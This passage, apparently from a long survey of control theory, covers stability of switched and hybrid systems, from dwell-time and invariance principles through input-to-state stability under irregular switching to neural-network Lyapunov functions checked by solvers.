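- a signal has weak dwell time τ_D if it contains infinitely many intervals of length at least τ_D without a switch;
- it has persistent dwell time τ_D, with period of persistence T, if in addition no more than T passes between the end of one such interval and the start of the next.

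Between these quiet intervals the system may switch as fast as it likes.

Hespanha's theorem covers linear modes ẋ = A_p x, each with a quadratic function V_p = xᵀP_p x that satisfies

A_pᵀP_p + P_pA_p ≤ −C_pᵀC_p.

As in the theory of multiple Lyapunov functions, V_p must be no higher when mode p returns than when it last ended. If every pair (C_p, A_p) is observable, then weak dwell time implies that x converges to the origin, and persistent dwell time with fixed τ_D and T implies exponential convergence at the same rate for every such switching signal.

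With a single common V the proof is short. Let a quiet interval begin at state x in mode p. Over the next τ_D units of time V falls by at least xᵀW_p x, where

W_p = ∫₀^(τ_D) e^(A_pᵀs) C_pᵀC_p e^(A_p s) ds.

This matrix, the observability Gramian, is positive definite exactly when (C_p, A_p) is observable. V therefore decreases by at least a fixed fraction in every quiet interval, and it never rises in between. If there are infinitely many quiet intervals, V converges to zero. If the time between them is also bounded, V decays exponentially.

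For Hespanha's two modes the fraction has a simple form. The largest factor by which a leg of length t can multiply |x| is

e^(−t)(t + √(1 + t²)),

which is 0.888 for t = 1. If τ_D = 1 and T = 9, |x| falls by at least 11 per cent for each quiet interval, and these begin no more than ten time units apart unless the intervals themselves last longer than one unit.

When the intervals between switches are short, the guaranteed decrease is almost zero. A digital controller that alternates between the two modes every 0.01 seconds has a dwell time, so it meets the theorem's conditions. Yet the state takes about eleven and a half hours to halve, although either mode alone would bring it almost to rest within ten seconds. An engineer who needs the loop to recover within a minute therefore can't rely on the theorem alone.

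### The output-injection proof

When the modes have different functions V_p, the value of the active function may jump up at a switch, so the fractions no longer simply multiply. Hespanha's proof handles this with output injection, a technique from state estimator design. The output of the active mode is y = C_p x.

First, the output has finite total energy. While mode p is active, V_p falls by at least the integral of |y|², and it has not risen by the time mode p returns. Adding up over all the runs of mode p bounds its share of the integral by the value of V_p when the mode first became active. For finitely many modes this gives

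∫ |y|² dt ≤ c|x(t₀)|²,

where the integral runs from any time t₀ to infinity and c does not depend on the signal.

Next, rewrite the law of motion as

ẋ = (A_p − K_pC_p)x + K_p y.

The two new terms cancel, so the trajectory is the same for any matrix K_p. Because the pair is observable, one can choose K_p so that the first term alone would shrink every state by any desired factor within τ_D. On legs shorter than τ_D, one sets K_p = 0. Over a stretch of such legs, the state grows by at most a factor of e^(aT), where a is the largest norm of the matrices A_p. Choosing K_p to shrink the state by a factor of 2e^(aT) during each quiet interval outweighs this growth.

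The trajectory is now the response of an exponentially stable linear system to an input K_p y with finite energy. Such a response also has finite energy, so for another constant c′,

∫ |x|² dt ≤ c′|x(t₀)|²,

again from any t₀ to infinity. The functions V_p already prove that |x| never exceeds some fixed multiple g of an earlier value. After time s, then, s|x(t₀ + s)|² ≤ g²c′|x(t₀)|². For s = 4g²c′ the norm has at least halved, and the same argument can start again from there. This proves exponential convergence with a rate that depends on τ_D, T and the matrices, but not on the particular signal.

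Without the bound T, this uniform rate disappears. Suppose Hespanha's system alternates between one time unit in mode 1 and a stretch of very fast switching, and each stretch lasts twice as long as the one before. Fast switching drives x₂ to zero and hardly changes x₁, while each unit in mode 1 multiplies x₁ by 2/e, or about 0.74. After n repetitions about 2ⁿ time units have passed, so x₁ decreases only like a power of time. The signal has weak dwell time and the state converges. But if a small constant d is added to ẋ₁, x₁ drifts during each fast stretch by about d times the stretch's length, and the state becomes unbounded as the stretches grow. Convergence under weak dwell time therefore provides no margin against a persistent error.

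### When some modes are not observable

If some pairs (C_p, A_p) are not observable, the state may not reach the origin. Hespanha proved that under persistent dwell time it still converges to the smallest subspace that contains the unobservable states of every mode and is invariant under every A_p. This subspace is the analogue of M for linear switched systems.

The subspace can be much larger than the set that solutions approach. Suppose mode 1 damps only the first coordinate (ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = 0) and mode 2 damps only the second, with V = |x|². Then x₂ cannot be determined from the output of mode 1, or x₁ from the output of mode 2. The smallest subspace that contains both axes is the whole plane, so the theorem does not exclude any point. But if the modes alternate, each running for one time unit, both coordinates are multiplied by 1/e every two units, and the state converges to the origin.

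Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel obtain a smaller set in *Invariance principles for switching systems via hybrid systems techniques* by also using the level at which each V_p settles. For signals with an ordinary dwell time τ_D, they assign to each mode p a set of states where V_p equals some limiting value r_p. Each of these states must also be the start or end of a trajectory of mode p that lasts τ_D/2 without V_p decreasing. The system's state approaches the union of these sets.

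In the example with two dampers, V tends to a single value r. V stays constant in mode 1 only on the vertical axis and in mode 2 only on the horizontal axis, so the union of the two modes' sets consists of the four points on the axes at distance √r from the origin. A continuous trajectory that approaches these isolated points cannot keep moving between them, so it settles at one. The proof by Goebel and colleagues also shows that while each mode is active, the state approaches that mode's set. If both modes recur forever, the limit must lie on both axes, and so r = 0. The proof needs both modes to recur because a signal that stays in mode 1 from some time on would leave x₂ at a nonzero value.

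With persistent dwell time, the state may leave the union during the fast switching between quiet intervals. Goebel and colleagues therefore add every state that the system can reach within time T, under arbitrary switching, on a path that starts and ends in the union. Even this larger set lies inside Hespanha's subspace. They also note that only modes with infinitely many quiet intervals matter. In one of their examples, mode 1 is ẋ = −x and mode 2 is a rotation, which never loses energy. Hespanha's subspace is again the whole plane. But if mode 2 has only finitely many quiet intervals, the state converges to the origin by the sharper theorem.

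### Observability for nonlinear modes

The rank test for observability has no direct counterpart when the modes are nonlinear. Hespanha, Liberzon and colleagues (2005), in *Nonlinear norm-observability notions and stability of switched systems*, replaced it with norm-observability, which bounds the size of the state by the size of the output and any input over some time interval. In the small-time version, a bound of this kind exists for every interval length, however short. If every mode is small-time norm-observable, there are functions V_p as above, and the switching signal has a weak dwell time, then the state converges to the origin.

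Mancilla-Aguilar and García need less from the output. Let mode p lose energy at the rate W_p(x) or faster. They require only that if W_p(x(t)) = 0 throughout some interval after time zero, however short, then x(0) = 0. Their example is

ẋ = −x/(1 + |x|⁴),  with W = |x|²/(1 + |x|⁴).

W is zero only at the origin, so the condition holds. But W is about 0.01 both at |x| = 0.1 and at |x| = 10, and it tends to zero as the state grows. A small output therefore does not imply a small state, so the mode is not norm-observable. The weaker condition is enough because the functions V_p already confine each trajectory to a bounded set. Within that set, the output cannot stay arbitrarily small over an interval of fixed length while the state stays away from the origin.

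Mancilla-Aguilar and García assume a positive average dwell time τ_D, which is somewhat stronger than assuming weak dwell time. They also obtain uniform convergence if τ_D and the chatter bound N₀ are the same for all switching signals. Any positive τ_D is enough, whereas results for strict Lyapunov functions require τ > ln μ/λ to compensate for upward jumps at switches. Here, the condition on V_p at each return to mode p rules out any lasting increase.

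This answers the question about the pendulum whose damping gain switches between 1 and 2. With either gain, ω can stay at zero over an interval of any length only if the pendulum hangs at rest. The energy function is therefore enough to prove that the pendulum comes to rest at the bottom from any start with |θ| < π and energy below 2, under any switching signal with a positive average dwell time. The strict function W already proved convergence under unrestricted switching, but for a machine with many joints, an engineer may have only the energy function.

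### Weakly invariant sets

Neither observability theorem applies if even one mode loses no energy. LaSalle's principle doesn't have this limitation, because it depends on whether a trajectory can remain among the states where V̇ = 0. Mancilla-Aguilar and García extend this idea to switched systems by tracking the state and the active mode together.

A set of pairs (x, p) is weakly invariant if, for each pair in the set, some admissible trajectory starts in state x and mode p and stays in the set forever. The invariance is weak because a different switching signal may take the same state out of the set. Let M be the largest weakly invariant set in which these trajectories also keep V_p at one fixed value whenever mode p is active. Suppose a bounded trajectory has a positive average dwell time and, for each mode p, V_p never rises from one moment in that mode to a later one. Then the trajectory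 approaches the set of states that appear in M.

The proof follows LaSalle's until the step x(tₙ + s) = φ(s, x(tₙ)), where φ now depends on the switching after time tₙ. It therefore considers the shifted trajectories x(t + tₙ) together with their shifted signals σ(t + tₙ). An average dwell time limits the number of switches in any interval, so the switching times of the shifted signals have convergent subsequences, and the signals converge to another signal with the same τ_D and N₀. At most N₀ switches may merge into one instant in the limit. The shifted trajectories converge to a trajectory under the limiting signal, and V_p is constant along it in each mode. In Hespanha's counterexample, the shifted signals contain more and more switches per unit of time and do not converge to any switching signal.

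One of their examples has a mode without any loss:

mode 1, for x₁ < 0: ẋ₁ = −2x₁ − 2x₂, ẋ₂ = 2x₁;
mode 2, for x₁ ≥ 0: ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁.

With V = |x|², V̇ = −4x₁² in mode 1 and V̇ = 0 in mode 2. Mode 2 is a pure rotation, so neither observability theorem applies. But the rotation carries every state except the origin out of the right half-plane within π time units, and V then falls in the left half-plane. Only the trajectory that stays at the origin keeps V constant, so M contains only the origin and the loop converges to it.

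The speed of convergence follows from the eigenvalues of mode 1, −1 ± i√3. A half-turn in that mode takes π/√3, or 1.81 time units, and multiplies the norm by e^(−π/√3) = 0.163. The half-turn in mode 2 leaves the norm unchanged. Each full turn therefore takes 4.96 time units and reduces the state's distance from the origin to about 16 per cent of its previous value. Because these travel times are fixed, the loop also has a dwell time, even though the controller does not limit switching.

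A year earlier, Bacciotti and Mazzi (2005), in *An invariance principle for nonlinear switched systems*, had extended LaSalle's principle to signals with an ordinary dwell time, and separately to constrained switching. Their theorems do not require observability, and as Goebel and colleagues note, they allow functions V with corners, where the gradient does not exist. However, their definition of invariance is looser, so the set that the state is shown to approach can be larger. In one of their examples, mode 1 is ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ and mode 2 is ẋ = −x. With V = |x|², V momentarily stops decreasing in mode 1 on the vertical axis, while in mode 2 it decreases everywhere except at the origin. Mode 2 also keeps a state on the vertical axis if it starts there. The theorem combines the states where V stops decreasing in mode 1 with the motion of mode 2, so it shows only that the state approaches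 a segment of that axis. Goebel and colleagues require both to come from the same mode, which leaves only the origin.

In a second example, mode 1 is the same, and mode 2 equals mode 1 for x₁ < 0 and is a rotation at unit speed for x₁ ≥ 0. Bacciotti and Mazzi's theorem gives convergence to a half-disc. Goebel and colleagues argue that their basic theorem reduces this set to the origin, but their argument fails for dwell times up to π. The rotation takes π time units to cross the right half-plane. For any shorter dwell time τ_D, each state on a half-circle has a lossless piece of trajectory of duration τ_D/2 ahead of or behind it, so half-circles of every radius meet the theorem's condition.

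The conclusion itself is correct, because both modes turn the state anticlockwise and each passage through the left half-plane multiplies the norm by 0.163. A stronger theorem in the same paper requires a lossless piece of trajectory both before and after each state in the limit set. The limit set is closed, so if it contained part of a half-circle, it would contain a last point from which neither mode could continue without loss. Mancilla-Aguilar and García's principle also gives the origin, because it uses trajectories over infinite time instead of short pieces.

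Requiring trajectories to stay in a set backward as well as forward in time also matters for systems without switching. Goebel and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose state x moves toward zero at speed |x| when |x| ≤ 1 and at speed 1 otherwise, and a function V that is zero for |x| ≤ 2 and positive outside. Every trajectory that starts in the interval from −2 to 2 stays there, with V constant, so a forward-only test cannot narrow the interval. Every trajectory from a nonzero state leaves the interval when followed backward in time, so the two-sided test correctly narrows it to zero.

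### Systems that jump

In the switched systems so far only the mode changes abruptly. Other closed loops also reset part of their state, such as a timer or an estimate in the controller's memory. Sanfelice, Goebel and Teel (2007), in *Invariance Principles for Hybrid Systems With Connections to Detectability and Asymptotic Stability*, cover both cases with a general hybrid system,

ẋ ∈ F(x) while x is in C,  x⁺ ∈ G(x) when x is in D,

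where x⁺ is the state just after a jump. F(x) and G(x) may contain several values, so a state may have more than one possible future. If C and D overlap, the system may either flow or jump there.

Their main assumption is that when a bounded sequence of trajectories converges, its limit is also a trajectory of the system. This holds if the sets C and D are closed and F and G satisfy mild continuity conditions. The assumption replaces the continuous dependence on initial states in LaSalle's proof. It follows that the limit set of a bounded trajectory is weakly invariant forward and backward in time. If V never increases during flows or jumps, it is also constant on that limit set.

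It follows that every state in the limit set is either one where flow leaves V unchanged, or one where a jump leaves V unchanged and which the system can also reach by such a jump. An example from the paper shows why the reachability requirement matters. In the upper half-plane the state rotates anticlockwise, and in the lower half-plane it jumps a quarter-turn anticlockwise. From (1, 0) the state travels along the upper half of the unit circle to (−1, 0), jumps to (0, −1), jumps again to (1, 0), and repeats. V = |x| never changes. The principle gives the exact limit set, which is the upper half-circle together with the point (0, −1). It excludes every other point on the lower right quarter of the circle because the system could reach such a point only by jumping from a point inside the lower left quarter, which it cannot reach while V stays constant. According to Sanfelice and colleagues,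 an earlier principle by Lygeros and others would give only the full circle.

A switched system fits this form if the mode is part of the state and may jump at any time. But the hybrid system then has trajectories that switch forever without any time passing. Such a trajectory can start from any continuous state, and it keeps both that state and V constant. Every state therefore belongs to a weakly invariant set, and the principle rules out none of them. To prevent this, Goebel and colleagues add a timer that restarts at each switch and must reach τ_D before the next one.

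Using several Lyapunov functions adds a further difficulty because the value of the active one can rise at a switch. A second invariance principle by Sanfelice and colleagues avoids this problem by using a non-negative output whose integral along the trajectory is finite, much as Barbalat's lemma does. The total energy loss is finite for each mode, so the rate of loss W_p can be this output even though the Lyapunov function V_p jumps between modes.

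Sanfelice and colleagues also extend the 1952 theorem to hybrid systems. If V is positive away from a closed and bounded target set and never rises near it, the target is stable. If, in addition, the lossless states with V = r contain no weakly invariant set for every small r > 0, the target is asymptotically stable. A related theorem shows that convergence is uniform. For any required accuracy, there is a single time after which every trajectory that remains in a given bounded region is within that distance of the target. As with LaSalle's original principle, the proof gives no way to compute that time.

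### Control laws with a discontinuity

A controller that pushes with full force in one direction or the other may have no dwell time at all. Suppose a motor opposes a pendulum's motion with a torque of fixed size c:

θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = −sin θ − c sign(ω).

The energy satisfies V̇ = −c|ω|, so the lossless states are again those with ω = 0. LaSalle's theorem does not apply because the right-hand side of the differential equation jumps there. A common remedy, due to Aleksei Filippov, lets the state's velocity at a discontinuity be any weighted average of the nearby velocities, so the motor's torque at ω = 0 can take any value between −c and c. Sanfelice and colleagues credit invariance principles for Filippov's solutions to Shevitz and Paden, and to Bacciotti and Ceragioli.

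For the pendulum to stay at ω = 0, the torque must cancel gravity. This is possible when |sin θ| ≤ c, so M is an interval of resting angles. For c = 0.1, the interval extends 5.7 degrees to each side of the bottom, and a pendulum that starts with |θ| < π and energy below 1.9 approaches the interval, but not necessarily the bottom. With the smooth torque −bω, the same energy function and set of lossless states gave convergence to the bottom.

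A real controller that can only push left or right reproduces these averages by switching rapidly between the two, as Hespanha's signal does between its two modes. Sanfelice and colleagues give another reason to include the averages. Even arbitrarily small errors in measuring the state lead to a model with set-valued velocities and jumps. A proof for a discontinuous control law that considers only the nominal command at each state can therefore miss resting points that appear when the sensors are slightly wrong.

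## 2007–2022: Switched systems with disturbances and irregular switching

The invariance principles of the 2000s mostly assume some minimum spacing between switches, and they describe the closed loop without disturbances. A controller that receives its measurements over a radio link can violate both assumptions. Let x be its error and d a disturbance, with

ẋ = −x + d while the link works,  ẋ = d while it is down.

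The link may fail and recover many times within a fraction of a second, so this loop has no dwell time.

Convergence without a disturbance also doesn't guarantee that x stays bounded with one. Suppose the link works for a total of 1/k seconds during the k-th second. If d = 0, x shrinks by the factor e^(−1/k) in that second. The sum of 1/k is infinite, so x converges to zero, roughly like 1/t. But with a constant nonzero d, the motion is close to ẋ = −x/t + d, and x grows like dt/2. If the link instead works for at least 0.1 seconds in every second, however that time is divided, the error at the end of each second is eventually at most about 10.5 times the largest disturbance.

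### Average dwell time with a disturbance

In *ISS of Switched Systems and Applications to Switching Adaptive Control* (2005), Vu, Chatterjee and Liberzon extended the average dwell-time theorem to input-to-state stability (ISS). A journal version, *Input-to-state stability of switched systems and switching adaptive control*, followed in 2007. The theorem requires a function V_p for each mode p, class K∞ functions α₁, α₂ and γ, and constants λ > 0 and μ ≥ 1 such that, for all modes p and q and all states x,

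- α₁(|x|) ≤ V_p(x) ≤ α₂(|x|);
- V̇_p ≤ −λV_p + γ(|d|) while mode p is active;
- V_p(x) ≤ μV_q(x).

The switched system is then ISS if its average dwell time τ exceeds ln μ/λ, the same threshold as without a disturbance.

The proof again follows v(t), the value of the active mode's function, but multiplies it by e^(λt). Between switches the product w = e^(λt)v satisfies ẇ ≤ e^(λt)γ(|d|), so only the disturbance can raise it. Each switch multiplies w by at most μ. Whatever the disturbance added at time s, only the switches after s can amplify it, and there are at most N₀ + (t − s)/τ of those before time t. Adding up the contributions and dividing by e^(λt) gives

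v(t) ≤ μ^(N₀) [e^(−ct)v(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−c(t−s)) γ(|d(s)|) ds],  c = λ − ln μ/τ.

If |d| never exceeds D, the integral is at most γ(D)/c, which proves ISS.

The tolerance for disturbances shrinks as τ approaches the threshold. For example, if μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the threshold is 2.77 seconds. A single mode would eventually bring v down to 2γ(D). Under switching with N₀ = 1, the bound on v is 16γ(D) for τ = 5.5 seconds and about 820γ(D) for τ = 2.8 seconds.

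Any finite set of ISS modes has functions that meet the first two conditions. The third condition is restrictive, as it was without disturbances. If μ = 1, the system is ISS under arbitrary switching.

Kundu and colleagues allow some modes to be unstable, provided that the decay in the stable modes outweighs both the growth in the unstable ones and the jumps at switches. In their example, V decays at rate 1.75 in one mode, grows at rate 2.17 in the other, and may double on each return to the stable mode. About 1.63 time units in the stable mode then offset a visit of one time unit to the unstable mode. *Towards ISS Disturbance Attenuation for Randomly Switched Systems* (Chatterjee and Liberzon, 2007) gives statistical versions of ISS for switching that is slow on average or follows a semi-Markov process. *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances*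 (2018) covers robots that switch between basic movements with different equilibria, and proves that the state eventually stays in a bounded region even though it cannot settle at a single point.

Vu and colleagues applied the theorem to the kind of supervisor that Hespanha and Morse had studied, which picks among ready-made controllers by comparing prediction errors. For nonlinear machines, earlier proofs covered only the case without disturbances, where the switching eventually stops. Vu and colleagues treated the prediction error as the disturbance and proved that all signals stay bounded even if the switching never stops. Their proof assumes that at least one model has a bounded prediction error, and that the machine's state is bounded whenever its input, output and disturbance are.

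The paper's example is ẏ = y² + pu + d, where p is −2, −1, 1 or 2 and the supervisor is not given its value. In a 1.5-second simulation with p = 1 and a random disturbance between −10 and 10, y stayed between −4 and 8. The proof gives a far weaker guarantee. It uses μ = 39,400, and its formula for the chatter bound N₀ gives about 6,500 switches, so the resulting bound on the Lyapunov function has nearly 30,000 digits. This proves that the state is bounded, but the bound is too large to be useful for showing that the state stays in a safe set.

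### Observability of a virtual output

The theorem of Vu and colleagues does not cover the radio link, because V = x²/2 stops falling whenever the link is down. Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Invariance Principles and Observability in Switched Systems with an Application in Consensus*, proved a result for weak functions that needs no dwell time. They start by restating LaSalle's principle. Let

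y = √(−V̇)

be a virtual output, which appears in the proof but which no sensor has to measure. If V is never negative, the integral of y² over all time is at most V(x(0)). Suppose that every trajectory whose output is zero at all times lies in a closed set Ω. Then every bounded trajectory approaches Ω. The search for the largest invariant set M becomes a question of what a zero output reveals about the state.

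Lee and colleagues use limits of trajectories because a single trajectory with zero output is not enough to describe the long-run behaviour of a switched system. They take a sequence of trajectories xₙ and times tₙ, with tₙ at least 2n after the start of xₙ. They keep the part of each xₙ between tₙ − n and tₙ + n, and shift time so that tₙ becomes zero. A function x̄ is a limiting zeroing-output solution if these pieces converge to it uniformly on every bounded interval and their outputs converge to zero at almost every time. The set Ω is weakly observable if every bounded limiting zeroing-output solution x̄ satisfies x̄(0) ∈ Ω.

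Their theorem assumes that trajectories stay uniformly bounded, that Ω is weakly observable, and that the output's energy from any time s onward is at most some continuous function of x(s). Every trajectory then approaches Ω. Suppose instead that one trajectory is at least ε away from Ω at arbitrarily late times, and centre the pieces on those times. The state is bounded and does not jump when the mode changes, so the same speed limit applies to every piece, however often the system switches. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, some subsequence of the pieces converges. The output energy left at late times tends to zero, so the limit x̄ is a limiting zeroing-output solution. But x̄(0) is at least ε away from Ω, which contradicts weak observability.

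The mode may switch ever faster along the sequence, and then the switching signals have no limit that is itself a switching signal. Mancilla-Aguilar and García (2017), in *Uniform asymptotic stability of switched nonlinear time-varying systems*, describe the limit by the share of time uᵢ(t) that the system spends in each mode around time t. If the modes do not themselves vary with time, x̄ satisfies

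x̄̇ = Σ uᵢ(t) fᵢ(x̄),  Σ uᵢ(t)|hᵢ(x̄)| = 0,

where hᵢ is the output in mode i and the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. An engineer therefore has to check every mixture of modes that the switching can approach. In Hespanha's counterexample, an equal mixture rests at any point on the horizontal axis with zero output, so weak observability of the origin fails, as it should.

For the pendulum whose damping gain switches between 1 and 2, each mixture of the two modes is also a pendulum with a gain between 1 and 2. The output is zero only when ω = 0, and a pendulum with less energy than it has at rest upright can keep ω = 0 only at the bottom. Energy alone is therefore enough to prove convergence under arbitrary switching, whereas the earlier theorems required a positive average dwell time.

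Mancilla-Aguilar and García illustrate the method with two modes:

mode 1: ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁;
mode 2: ẋ₁ = −x₁^(1/3) + ax₂, ẋ₂ = −ax₁, with a > 0.

Mode 1 is a pure rotation, and V = |x|²/2 decreases only in mode 2, at the rate |x₁|^(4/3). Mode 2 must be active for a total of at least δ₀ in every window of length T₀, but the individual intervals may become arbitrarily short. In the limit, u₂ is then positive for part of every window, and zero output forces x̄₁ = 0 at those times. At almost all of those times, the derivative of x̄₁, which is (u₁ + au₂)x̄₂, must also be zero, so x̄₂ = 0 and the limit trajectory passes through the origin. The argument depends on both modes rotating the state in the same direction. If a were −1, the rotations would cancel in an equal mixture of the modes, and the state could rest anywhere on the vertical axis.

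Their general theorem allows a different weak function for each mode, provided that each function never increases between any two times when its mode is active. Under stronger smoothness conditions, they also prove a converse: if the undisturbed system is globally uniformly asymptotically stable, the check on mixtures always succeeds.

### Robots with unreliable links

Lee and colleagues apply their principle to wheeled robots that must agree on a position and a heading. Robot i obeys

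ẋᵢ = vᵢ cos θᵢ,  ẏᵢ = vᵢ sin θᵢ,  θ̇ᵢ = wᵢ,

so it controls its forward speed and its turning rate but cannot move sideways. Earlier work on such problems usually imposed a dwell time on the communication network. Lee and colleagues object that engineers may not be able to assign a dwell time to link failures. They assume instead that there are constants T and τₐ > 0 with the following property. In every window of length T, the communication patterns that are active for a total of at least τₐ together connect all the robots.

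Each robot drives forward or backward according to how far its current neighbours are ahead of or behind it, and turns toward their headings. All the robots also add the same periodic signal p(t) to their turning rates. This signal stays at zero for a time T, turns the robots through an angle that is not a multiple of 180 degrees, returns to zero for a while, and then turns them back.

Without p(t), two robots side by side with the same heading could stay apart forever, because neither is ahead of the other. The proof first shows that differences in heading vanish exponentially. In any limiting zeroing-output solution, the robots therefore have a common heading, and during a pause their positions must agree along it. After the turn, the same argument applies along a second direction, so their positions agree completely. The turning signal has the same purpose as the sinusoidal command that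 lets an adaptive controller learn two parameters. Barbalat's lemma would show only that the output tends to zero, not that the robots meet.

The robots converge to a common position and heading from any start. In a simulation of four robots, the network cycled through three patterns, each lasting π/(3(k + 1)) time units in the k-th period. The differences between the robots converged to zero even though the intervals between switches also shrank to zero. The design requires the robots to share a clock for p(t), and the model has no disturbance, so the theorem does not bound how far apart wheel slip or measurement errors could keep them.

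### Output-persistent excitation and iISS

Haimovich and Mancilla-Aguilar brought disturbances and irregular switching together for integral input-to-state stability (iISS), in which the accumulated disturbance bounds the state. In *A Characterization of Integral ISS for Switched and Time-varying Systems* (2017), Haimovich and Mancilla-Aguilar fix a set S of permitted switching signals and require one iISS estimate for all of them. Under mild conditions on the modes, they prove that this holds exactly when the system has two properties, both uniform over S:

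- with no input, it is globally asymptotically stable;
- with an input u, |x(t)| ≤ α₁(|x(0)|) + α₂(∫₀ᵗ α(|u(s)|) ds) + c for some class K functions α₁, α₂ and α and a constant c ≥ 0.

The second property is only that an input of finite energy, measured by the integral, keeps the state bounded. The proof first shows that c can be zero. If the input's energy is large compared with the starting state, the boundedness estimate gives a bound in terms of that energy. Otherwise, the proof divides future time into windows, each long enough for the system without input to come close to the origin. With enough windows, at least one contains very little of the energy. In that window the disturbed trajectory stays near the undisturbed one and ends close to the origin. From then on, the boundedness estimate limits the state to a small amount plus a term that depends on the input's energy. The number of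 windows is the same for every signal in S.

To establish both properties at once, an engineer can use a weak function and an output h, as in the theorem that Angeli, Sontag and Wang proved in 2000. The first requirement is output dissipation. One storage function V, bounded above and below by class K∞ functions of |x|, must satisfy

V̇ ≤ −α₃(|h|) + σ(|u|)

in every mode, or an integrated version of this inequality, where α₃ is of the same kind as in that theorem and σ is in class K. The second is output-persistent excitation. For every ε between 0 and 1 there must be a time T and an amount r > 0 such that, if an undisturbed trajectory keeps |x| between ε and 1/ε for a time T, then

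∫ |h|² dt ≥ r

over that time. For a system without switching whose law is fixed in time, this is equivalent to weak zero-detectability, the second condition in the 2000 theorem.

In the radio-link example, let h be |x| while the link works and zero while it is down. The function V = ln(1 + x²) then satisfies

V̇ ≤ −2h²/(1 + h²) + |d|

whether or not the link works. The output is persistently exciting exactly when, for some T, every window of length T contains at least a fixed amount of working time. The link that works for 0.1 seconds in every second passes, and the one that works for 1/k seconds fails. The theorem proves only iISS for the first link, although a direct calculation gave ISS.

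Output-persistent excitation is usually hard to check from its definition. In *New Stability Criteria for Switched Time-Varying Systems* (2011), Lee, Tan and Nesic give three ways to replace the system with a simpler one. An engineer may change the output to one that vanishes in the limit whenever the original does, drop terms of the dynamics that vanish with the output, or add outputs obtained from auxiliary functions. Mancilla-Aguilar and García's check on mixtures can also establish the condition.

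Haimovich and Mancilla-Aguilar apply their results to an inverter, a circuit that produces alternating current, with a load whose current saturates. Neither switch position alone brings the circuit to rest, so the controller must keep alternating without staying too long in either position. For a suitable range of dwell times, they prove iISS with the input voltage u as the disturbance. If the integral of |u| is finite, all currents and voltages in the circuit converge to zero. An earlier simulation had shown the circuit diverging under a bounded voltage, so it is not ISS.

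Real links also delay messages, and the state of a system with delays must include part of its past. Mancilla-Aguilar, Rojas-Ruiz and Haimovich (2022), in *Characterization of Integral Input-to-State Stability*, proved that the exact two-part characterisation still holds for broad classes of such systems, provided a small input changes the trajectories only slightly.

### One bound for all switching signals

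Each of these guarantees depends on the set of signals it covers. Suppose the radio link switches on and off very fast and works for a fraction q of the time. The average motion is ẋ = −qx + d, so the error can reach D/q. The loop is ISS for every fixed q > 0, but no single bound holds for all such q. Testing many links and finding that each one converges therefore gives no guarantee for the next. The class of signals must include a positive lower limit on q, and the engineer must either prove that the real link satisfies it or state it as an assumption.

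For undisturbed trajectories, output-persistent excitation ensures that V falls by at least ρ in each window of length T while the trajectory's norm stays between ε and 1/ε, with the same ρ for every switching signal. If V starts at V₀, the trajectory must therefore leave that range within about V₀/ρ windows.

Even a uniform guarantee does not extend to new combinations of the permitted signals. Haimovich and Mancilla-Aguilar show this with the matrices

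A₁ = [−1 −100; 10 −1],  A₂ = [−1 10; −100 −1],

and a set S with only two signals, "always mode 1" and "always mode 2". Both modes are stable linear systems, so the system is iISS uniformly over S. But switching at the end of each quarter-turn about triples the norm of the state every time, much as in Branicky's example.

The same example shows that output dissipation is sufficient for iISS but not necessary. Without an input, a storage function for S would never increase in either mode, so it could not increase under any switching sequence. No such function can exist if some of these sequences make the state diverge. Verifying a learned controller and its replacement separately covers S but none of the signals that switch between the two controllers.

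| Result | Switching allowed | Function required | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Average dwell time above ln μ/λ | An ISS-Lyapunov function for each mode, within a factor μ of the others | ISS |
| Lee and colleagues | No dwell time, but Ω must be weakly observable | An output with finite energy, usually from a weak function, and bounded trajectories | Convergence to Ω without disturbances, uniform if Ω is uniformly stable |
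| Mancilla-Aguilar and García | No dwell time, but every limiting mixture must pass the zero-output check | A weak function for each mode that is no higher at later times in that mode | Uniform asymptotic stability without disturbances |
| Haimovich and Mancilla-Aguilar | Any set of signals for which the output is persistently exciting | One storage function with output dissipation in every mode | iISS, uniform over the set |

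## 2017–2026: Lyapunov functions found by training and checked by solvers

The theorems so far assume a known function V. People can rarely guess one for a neural network controller, so researchers train a second network to act as V and check it with a solver. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues covered a region with small neighbourhoods and checked one state in each. Later methods use solvers that check whole boxes of states at once. These methods require V to strictly decrease, and in their basic form they assume that the engineer knows the machine's equations. The next two sections relax these requirements.

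Many of these methods treat the closed loop in discrete time, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), where x⁺ is the next state. They require

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. After k steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value.

### The training loop

Computer scientists call the usual procedure counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It repeats four steps:

1. The learner sets the weights of the controller π and of V.
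2. A quick search looks for counterexamples, which are states where V is not positive or does not fall fast enough.
3. The learner adds these states to its training data and adjusts both networks to reduce the violations.
4. When the quick search finds nothing more, a verifier examines the whole region. It either proves that no counterexample exists or returns a suspect state, and training resumes.

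Designers can build some of the conditions into V itself. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

V(x) = |N(x) − N(0)| + |(εI + RᵀR)x|₁,

where N is a neural network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, ε is a small positive number and |·|₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Whatever the weights, this V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so the solver only has to check that it falls.

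The quick search is usually projected gradient descent. It starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in a direction that makes the violation worse, pulling it back whenever it leaves the region. This needs only gradients, which graphics processors compute quickly. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, instead called a slow solver in every round. Yang and colleagues found that the quick search was enough to guide training and ran a solver only afterwards.

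A counterexample refutes V, but not necessarily the controller, so the learner may need to change only V.

### Why a low training loss is not a proof

Training minimises a loss, typically the average violation over the sampled states. In continuous time, the part of the loss that concerns the decrease of V is

(1/N) Σ max(0, V̇(xₖ) + ε|xₖ|²),

where ε sets a margin. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, the 2026 paper about holding an iron ball at a chosen height, starts with 15,000 samples. If V̇ breaks the margin by 0.5 at one of them and nowhere else, the average is only 0.00003. An average of zero means that no sample breaks the condition, but says nothing about the states between samples.

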